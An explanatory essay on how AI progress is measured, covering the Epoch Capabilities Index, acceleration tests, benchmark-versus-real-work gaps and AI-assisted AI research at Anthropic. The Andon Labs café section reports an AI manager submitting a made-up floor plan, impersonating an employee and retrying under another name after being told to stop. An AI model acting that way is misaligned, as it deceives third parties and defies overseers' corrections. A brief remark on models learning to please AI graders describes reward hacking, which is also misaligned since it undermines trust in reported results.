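Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 scores 12%, one at 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88% and one at 170 scores 98%. Above 170 the benchmark barely distinguishes between models, because another ten points of ability add less than two percentage points. Suppose the model at 160 also takes a harder benchmark with the same slope and scores 12%. The harder benchmark's difficulty must then be 170, so it can measure models up to about 190. The two results also make it possible to compare a model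 that took only the easier test with one that took only the harder one.

Ho and colleagues estimate all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by choosing the values that best predict the actual scores. They exclude models with three or fewer results. They find that ability rises steadily over time, and the calculation doesn't assume this rise because it doesn't use release dates or computing power.

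The formula doesn't determine the scale. For example, adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. The scale has no natural zero, so a model at 150 isn't "15% better" than one at 130.

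Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). Converted to the index's published scale, their formula implies that the time horizon doubles about every 4.5 points. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks models can complete.

A single number can't describe a model completely. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The best model can also depend on the subject. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics,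 but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### The trend since 2024

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record since September 2024, and found a rise of 14 points a year. A separate line through ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by only 6 points a year. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a rise of 14 points a year would double the time horizon about every four months, which is close to METR's latest estimate.

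An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, put the rate of increase at 8.3 points a year before a change of pace and 15.5 after it. Its lower rate probably differs from the newer analysis's because the two start at different times. The earlier one starts in December 2021, so it includes a steep climb from DeepMind's Gopher (104 points) to GPT-4 (126), while the newer one starts with GPT-4.

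The two analyses probably give different values for the higher rate because Epoch AI drew the lines differently. The earlier analysis used one continuous line with a bend, while the newer one used two separate lines, which were nearly 5 points apart at the date the first reasoning models appeared. A continuous line can't jump, so it covers those points by bending earlier and rising faster. The bend fit best at April 8, 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The disagreement is also within the margin of error, since the earlier analysis had 90% intervals of 13 to 18 points a year after the bend and 6 to 11 before it.

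Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Epoch AI's November 11 newsletter gave it an index score of 174, above the previous high of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two as the top models on the index.

Fable 5.2's score of 174 is high for November. The 14-point trend predicted 168 for the middle of the month, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record. But Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 in November, possibly because Epoch AI recalculates every score as it adds results and benchmarks. It added seven benchmarks shortly before July 8, for example. If recalculation explains Astra's three extra points and raised Fable 5.2's score by about as much, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the September scale, which is still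 above the trend but well inside the interval.

The measured pace also depends on the choice of endpoints. The record was 153 in November 2025 and rose by 21 points over the next year, 1.5 times the trend rate. But the 2025 record was about a point below the trend line, and the 2026 record was well above it. Progress may have sped up, but two models are weak evidence of that.

### Whether progress has sped up

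Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves. The simplest was a straight line, which represents a constant pace of progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a single line that could bend. The other five curved upwards at different rates. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

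A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data well, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data they hadn't been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the models released before a cutoff date, then measured the curve's error in predicting the scores of models from the next six months. It then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the test. It also tried versions of the data with a value filled in for every day between releases, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

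Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Across those three, the pair of separate lines predicted best, with a jump when reasoning models appeared and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Several of the upward curves did almost as well. The test therefore supports a change of pace around 2024, but it doesn't show whether the pace has been steady since then or is still increasing, which would lead to very different forecasts.

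The three measures aren't independent evidence. FrontierMath, for example, counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. Epoch AI also knew about reasoning models when it chose the curves, and testing on later data doesn't correct for that.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under limits like WeirdML's, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the WeirdML data included only about a year from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

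If the first explanation is right, the acceleration may be narrower than an index of "general capability" implies. The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. It also can't tell which change caused the acceleration, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

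### Records come in steps

The trend line rises a little every day, but the top score rises only when a new model beats it, which happened in 13 of the 24 months from September 2024 to August 2026. The increases ranged from 0.3 points, when GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5, to 6.6 points, when o1-mini passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in September 2024.

The longest wait for a new record was the year GPT-4 held the top score, which ended in February 2024 when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. By December 2024, o1 had raised the record by another 16 points, more than a year's worth of progress at the current rate. The record also didn't show that other developers were catching up while GPT-4 led. Google's best model scored 115 in May 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Instant scored 121 that August.

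Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be a much bigger step when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Epoch AI's table has no score for it but includes Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of the later Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and it scored 162.5. Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, had scored 157.7. Anthropic's best public model therefore improved by almost 5 points in 12 days, which would take four months at the usual rate.

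Fable 5's jump raised the overall record by only 0.8 points, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 161.7 in April. Anthropic had mostly caught up with the trend. Progress then returned to its earlier rate, and the record rose by 3.5 points in the three months between Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with the 3.3 expected from the trend. Anthropic's next models scored 161.6 (Opus 5, in July) and 164 (Fable 5.1).

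Fable 5's score may be a little too low. Its safeguards blocked some test questions, which evaluators could either count as failures or pass to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its own index. The article adds that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate Mythos 5 independently, because the company had not released it publicly.

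### How long it takes to see progress

Fourteen points a year is about 1.2 points a month. The 90% interval for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, runs from 145.3 to 148.5. That 3.2-point width equals nearly three months of progress. Intervals for newer models are wider. Fable 5's runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or five and a half months of progress. Recalculations can also move a score by a month's progress or more. For instance, GPT-5.2 had 152.0 in Epoch AI's earlier table and 153.3 in the September one.

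Of the 12 records set after o1-mini began the series in September 2024, only o1's had an interval entirely above that of the model it replaced. For each of the five latest records in the September data, the table shows how far back the nearest record with a non-overlapping interval is.

| Record model | Released | Score | 90% interval | Latest earlier record without overlap | Time between them |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
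| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | GPT-5 Pro | 2.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | GPT-5 Pro | 4.0 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.5 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 4.4 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.9 months |

This is a strict test, because two models can differ reliably even if their intervals overlap slightly. If the errors in their scores are independent, two models with intervals as wide as Fable 5's need to be about 4.5 points apart to differ reliably, which takes almost four months at the usual rate. Some errors probably affect all recent models in the same way, so a smaller gap might be enough. The index can generally show that the best models have improved over about three to six months, but usually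 not over a single month, unless a release is as large a step as o1.

A change in the rate of progress takes longer to detect than a rise in the scores. If progress had doubled to 28 points a year in June 2026, the record score would have been about 6 points above the old trend by mid-November, just reaching the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval. An increase of one half, to 21 points a year, would take at least twice as long to show up. So a new record or a quiet summer is usually not enough evidence to conclude that AI progress has sped up or stalled.

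Whether a month shows progress also depends on the index. GPT-6 Astra was 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI, twice what the trend predicts for the two months between them. But the two models performed similarly on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis (2026) did find large gains on individual tests. The hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could decline to answer, fell from 92% to 51%. Astra also did better on long office projects, although the presentation of its work was worse.

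Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 was barely better than Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and much better on others. A user can therefore notice a big difference in one month, or none, depending on what they use the model for. Developers have finer measures, such as how well a model predicts text during its initial training, but outsiders rarely see them.

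### A change that needs no index

Some changes are large enough to see without a statistical model. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Epoch AI had revised the problems between the two scores, so the tests weren't identical, but the revision is unlikely to explain much of the 92-point rise.

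Astra accounted for only part of the rise. Claude Fable 5, released three months earlier, scored 87.8% on the revised problems, according to OpenAI figures that the software company Vellum reproduces.

A single benchmark can also be more sensitive than the index when scores on that benchmark are in the middle of the range. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the record on the index rose from about 147.5 to 166. If Tier 4 followed the index's formula over that period, its slope was about 0.36, and an average month of progress would have added about 10 percentage points to a score near 50%. The standard error at that level is about 7 points on a test of 50 problems, so one month's gain would be barely visible and two months' gain fairly clear.

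This sensitivity doesn't last, because with the same slope and the usual rate of progress, scores would rise from 20% to 80% in six or seven months. Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, so researchers now need harder problems to measure further progress in mathematics.

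## Whether benchmark gains carry over to open-ended work

Models have improved fastest on tasks whose results a program can check, such as FrontierMath's problems and METR's software projects. Most jobs contain few tasks like that. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. A manager, by contrast, has to decide what to work on, deal with whatever goes wrong, and wait months to learn whether a decision was good.

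People who expect AGI soon and those who expect it later mostly agree that models are worse at open-ended work. They disagree about how long this weakness will keep AI from replacing whole jobs. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin suggests that this may be the biggest uncertainty left about AI.

### Why quick feedback matters

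Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. If a coding task comes with ten tests, a developer can have a model try it a thousand times in parallel, score all the attempts within minutes, and train the model to favor the approaches that worked. Partial success helps too, because an attempt that passes seven tests scores higher than one that passes three.

A café provides much poorer feedback. Its manager makes hundreds of decisions about stock, staff and prices, but at the end of the month sees only one bank balance, which also depends on the rent and the weather. Nobody can rerun the month a thousand times to find out which decisions helped. Experts could grade each decision, but they are slow and expensive. AI graders are cheaper, but a model may learn to get high grades from them without doing the work well.

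Wiblin says that METR and many others have found the amount of feedback to be the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. AI developers also have commercial reasons to concentrate on coding. Programmers earn a lot, so companies will pay for models that can do programming work, and AI developers want to automate their own research. Some of the lag in other kinds of work may therefore come from neglect, and that part could shrink quickly if AI developers changed their priorities.

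### Office tasks, vending machines and a café

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, tests models on well-defined office tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, which come from 44 occupations, including real estate broker and personal financial adviser. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in September 2025, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer over Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

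People graded the GDPval answers in 2025, but AI models graded the later ones and might be too generous to other models. Wiblin notes that less than a year earlier, AI graders still preferred the human answers, so the models must have improved a lot. A more serious limitation is that every GDPval task is well specified. A financial adviser's job includes noticing that a client needs a new plan, but a GDPval task starts after someone has noticed this.

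Vending-Bench 2 comes closer to testing a whole job, though in a simulation. A model gets $500 and a vending machine and has to make as much money as it can. In mid-2025 models finished with about $1,000, and a year later with about $10,000. Its creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000.

It isn't clear how far this applies to business in general. The best strategy is to talk suppliers into almost giving their goods away, then sell only items with very high margins, such as family-sized bags of crisps. Models don't stop to work this out. Some recent models have also earned less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically, so a lower score doesn't always mean a less capable model.

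AA-Briefcase, released in summer 2026, gives models about a month's work in fields such as product management and industry strategy. They have to sort through thousands of disorganised files and balance different people's demands. Fable 5 did best, but it fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

That score is low partly because the standard is strict. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each one 84% of the time, it will meet all 20 in 3% of tasks. At 95% on each requirement, it would complete 36% of tasks. A moderate improvement could therefore look like a breakthrough. A model that gets 84% of a project right may still save a person a lot of time, as long as finding the mistakes doesn't take longer than doing the work.

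Some experiments give models real-world projects. In the AI Village, several models work on tasks such as raising money for charity. They have raised $2,000, attracted 98 newsletter subscribers and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Earlier models often completely lost track of what they were doing. Newer ones are much better but still spend too much time planning and not enough carrying out their plans.

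Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has gone further by putting models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas and supervises them through the messaging service Slack. It arranged electricity and broadband, and it usually orders the food and coffee on time. But it also ordered 120 eggs, which the café had no way to cook, and it submitted a made-up floor plan when it applied for permission to put tables outside. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

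The café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The San Francisco shop, run by a Claude-based manager called Luna, saw its balance fall from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handles daily operations reasonably well but does hardly any long-term planning.

New businesses run by people often lose money at first, and many close within a few years. Without a human manager running a similar café on the same budget, it's hard to say how much of the loss Mona caused. The invented floor plan and the impersonation are clearer evidence of poor management, because a competent manager wouldn't do either.

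All these results date from early July 2026 or before, and stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra have come out since.

### METR's tests of judgment

METR had noticed the same unevenness in research. In June, METR (2026) reported running Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, many of them related to research and development. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR's September evaluation of Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) included Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and a separate test of conceptual reasoning.

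The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tests of this kind to METR's work on time horizons. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation is much closer to METR's real work than fixing a bug, because the model has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how the measurement could go wrong. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

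News reports of the evaluation-design results appear to conflict. Newsroom America says that METR's staff didn't consider any AI-designed evaluation useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal describes the first result slightly differently, saying that no design was good enough for METR to use. The two results are compatible if METR's bar is for competent work and METR would only run an evaluation that was better than that.

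The improvement within a year suggests that models are getting better at judgment, but it doesn't show how quickly. The gap between "clearly below" and "borderline above" can't be measured, so nobody can say how long the next step will take. There are also few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

### How often agents succeed inside OpenAI

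Companies that use their own models every day can measure success on real work. OpenAI's staff give coding agents research assignments, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well the agents do. The table shows how often agents finished without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI grouped the assignments by how long it estimated they would take a person.

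| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success on assignments of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on assignments of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows are rough estimates, made by drawing METR's success curve through each month's two rates and treating the two groups as assignments of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. They show that OpenAI's agents have much shorter horizons on the company's own assignments than on METR's tasks, where GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week.

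The rates also vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for users. This doesn't fit a simple division between verifiable and open-ended work, since programs can test code. The code may have to work with a large system that the tests don't cover, or run very fast as well as give correct results, while monitoring may be fairly routine. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

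### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), written shortly after OpenAI published its data, the author and investor Ramez Naam used OpenAI's and Google's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how long a task their models should be able to complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that the horizons predicted in AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, were more than 100 times the internal ones.

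Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from benchmarks would then be about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google. The 16-minute figure matches the table's estimate for October, and nine hours is also plausible. Since 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, a 50% horizon of one working week would correspond to an 80% horizon of about eight hours.

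Naam's estimate for September 1, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models, also seems too high. It is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon. By the same rule of thumb, it would mean a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, over three times what METR's new tasks indicate for Astra. The 33-fold gap is therefore the better figure to examine, though part of it comes from differences in what METR and OpenAI measure.

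The human times are probably not equivalent. METR timed newcomers to each project, whereas OpenAI's estimates are presumably for people who know its systems. Wiblin thinks an experienced employee might in some cases need only a tenth of the time a newcomer would. If OpenAI's staff were three times as fast as METR's testers, the gap would shrink from 33-fold to 11-fold.

METR and OpenAI also define success differently. METR generally leaves a model to work alone and then checks the result. OpenAI's rates count only assignments that agents finished without human intervention. Needing one sentence of clarification might count against an agent, although a new employee might well have asked the same question.

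Some real assignments may also be impossible, an objection critics have raised with Naam. Researchers often try things without knowing whether they can work. If 15% of OpenAI's October assignments were impossible for anyone, the agents' success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the implied 80% horizon would be about 34 minutes instead of 16.

The 80% horizon is a poor choice for this comparison because small changes in the data can change it a lot. If agents had succeeded on 37% of the longer assignments instead of 35%, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would fall to about 10 minutes, even though the agents had done better. At 33%, it would be about 24 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in both cases.

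The internal horizons of nine and 16 minutes are also in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. If that holds for the companies' own work, a small improvement could raise both horizons to 30 minutes. That alone would reduce the gap to about 18-fold at OpenAI and 12-fold at Google.

OpenAI's figures could also be biased in the other direction. If employees give agents only work they expect the agents to do well, the success rate across all research work would be lower and the true gap larger.

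A comparison at 50% success avoids some of these problems. Astra's working week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table. If OpenAI's staff are three times as fast as METR's testers, the gap shrinks to about sixfold, which is still large. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

Naam is therefore right that nobody should read METR's chart as a measure of what AI can do in a real job, but METR didn't present it as one. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as extremely unrealistic, and notes that METR's researchers listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, the first being that their tasks are scored automatically. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so an 18-fold gap is well within the range it expects.

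### Whether the gap is closing

A large gap between benchmark tasks and real assignments matters much less if models are improving at the same rate on both. An eighteen-fold gap is a little more than four doublings. If time horizons on real assignments doubled every 3.6 months, which is METR's latest estimate for its own tasks, performance on real assignments would be about 15 months behind the benchmark.

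Naam thinks the gap is growing, and Faisal reports that it has roughly tripled since June. The table shows a similar increase over a slightly longer period, but only at 80% success. From March to October, OpenAI's implied 80% horizon rose by a factor of 1.3, while METR's trend would give a factor of 3.9, so the gap tripled.

At 50% success, OpenAI's horizon rose by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest trend but faster than the seven-month doubling time METR originally reported. On this measure, the gap widened by a factor of only about 1.5.

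The two measures give very different forecasts. If the 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a working week on the company's own assignments by about the middle of 2028. At the growth rate in the table, the 80% horizon will take about 11 years to get there. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because each rests on two data points. The 11-year estimate is especially weak, since a change of two percentage points in one success rate could move the October horizon by nearly half.

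Other results are even harder to convert into a rate. Wiblin mentions an Anthropic report that Claude's success rate on its harder open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months, with most of the gain coming after a switch to Mythos. This is very fast progress, but programming gives better feedback than most open-ended work.

On Vending-Bench 2, models' earnings rose in a year from a sixtieth of what a good human is estimated to earn to a sixth, narrowing the gap from $59,000 to $50,000. Two scores are too few to tell whether earnings will keep multiplying or grow by a fixed amount each year. Models would pass the human estimate in about nine months if their earnings kept growing tenfold a year, but would take more than five years if they gained another $9,000 a year.

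METR has found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, which might suggest that performance on messy, open-ended work will follow the same trend with a lag. But METR can calculate a time horizon only for tasks where it can score success, so the evidence is weakest for this kind of work.

Wiblin says no existing test can show whether models are improving faster on clean tasks or on messy ones, which he considers one of the most important open questions for forecasting AI's effects. The tasks differ so much that it's unclear what it would mean for a model to get 20% better at one kind and 10% better at the other. If Andon Labs' businesses made a profit and competed successfully with human managers, he would take that as strong evidence that AI was close to doing entire jobs. That success would be easy to recognise, but it wouldn't show how fast the gap between performance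 on clean and messy tasks had been closing beforehand.

Researchers could measure the rate directly by giving models the same project in two forms. In the messy form, a model would get what an employee originally got, such as a vague request, scattered files and colleagues who want different things. In the clean form, someone would already have decided what to do, collected the relevant information and written tests for the result. The same people would estimate how long each form takes. Experts would judge the messy results without knowing whether a person or a model had done the work. Each model would then have a horizon for clean work and another for messy work, in the same units.

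The important result would be how the ratio of the clean-work horizon to the messy-work horizon changed from one model to the next. If the ratio stayed constant, messy work would be trailing clean work by a fixed delay, and if it rose, messy work would be falling further behind. Researchers would have to rerun older models alongside each new one so that they didn't mistake a change in the judges' standards for a change in the models.

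Such a test would need about a year to produce a useful result. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months on clean projects and every five months on messy ones, the ratio between them would grow by a factor of only about 1.9 in that time, while the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. Comparing clean and messy versions of the same projects would cancel some of that error, but researchers would still need many projects and several generations of models.

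## Whether AI's help with AI research will change the pace

The trends in time horizons and benchmark scores come mostly from years when people did nearly all AI research themselves. At Anthropic, for example, models now write most of the code and also run experiments. If this speeds up research enough, the next models will be better than the old trends predict, and they will speed up research further.

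If AI's help with research speeds up progress, a trend line fitted to 2024 and 2025 would underestimate later capabilities, and AGI forecasts based on it would be too late. Tracking releases month by month may not give much warning, because a doubling of the pace takes about five months to become clear on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and companies use their newest models internally before outsiders can test them.

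### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a company gives its researchers a new model, which takes over part of their work, such as writing code for experiments. The researchers can then test more ideas each month. Some of these ideas are algorithmic improvements, which let the company train an equally good model with less computing power. The company uses these improvements in its next training run, so the next model is better than it would otherwise have been and can take over more of the research.

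AI can speed up AI research without progress continuing to accelerate. Suppose the first doubling of training efficiency takes 12 months, and each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before because researchers find the easy improvements first. If each doubling also makes research 1.5 times as fast, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling makes research twice as fast, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the second takes about 14 months and the third about 16. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to say which case applies.

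### Limited computing power and harder ideas

Two things slow the loop. Each new idea takes more effort to find than the last, and researchers need computing power to test ideas by training models. Writing code faster doesn't give them more chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed of research is proportional to the square root of their product. In this model, if researchers get four times as much done with the same chips, research goes only twice as fast.

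AI's effect on overall progress is even smaller than its effect on engineering. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of researchers' work and algorithmic improvements account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more data. For example, if engineering takes up half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast, researchers get through their whole job 1.8 times as fast. With the same chips, research goes 1.35 times as fast, and if algorithms account for 60% of progress, overall progress is 1.2 times as fast. Even if AI did the engineering instantly, the figure would rise only to 1.25. For a much larger effect, AI would have to help with the other half of the job, which includes deciding what to try.

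### Code and research judgment at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed public account of how a company uses its own models. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. Code review has also become a new bottleneck, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

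In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in its February risk report, but METR (2026) thought that survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. An experiment would be better evidence, and METR (2026) has run one with software developers. Early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down, and newer ones seem to speed them up, but METR no longer considers the method reliable.

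Claude does very well when someone else has set the goal. In one test, it has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In a larger project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, and the computing cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

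Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier.

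The test favours Claude, since the researchers' choices in those 129 cases were known to be poor. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice was strong, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. At these rates, Claude would beat the researchers more than half the time only if over two thirds of their decisions were poor. That seems unlikely for skilled researchers, so Claude was probably still worse at choosing what to do next, although the rise from 51% to 64% suggests it was improving.

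### METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether its models were improving faster and how much of this was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, held around 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use its models for free.

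METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress in that earlier period was already fast, because it included the arrival of reasoning models. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimate of the acceleration depends on how it analyses the AECI data.

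| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---:|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the recent improvement look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

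A doubling of the overall pace implies much more help from AI than a 1.4-fold increase. If algorithms account for 60% of progress and training runs grow at their usual rate, algorithms must improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace. In Cotra's square-root model, this requires researchers to get about seven times as much done, compared with 2.8 times for a 1.4-fold increase. Cotra's own range for a doubling is four to nine times, which she raises to roughly ten because ideas have become harder to find since the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12 times, but METR distrusts this kind of self-assessment.

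It also matters whether Anthropic's models are improving faster or made a single jump with Mythos. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump, but the unreleased models in METR's data don't. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data quite well. That fit still shows some acceleration, though less than METR's main estimate.

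METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding progress back. But METR thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and it said AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. The estimate covers only tasks that a program or a model can grade, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

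Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. The redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, its reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR kept the right to say where its findings depended on redacted material, and Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions. That makes the conclusions more credible than a company's own statement, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

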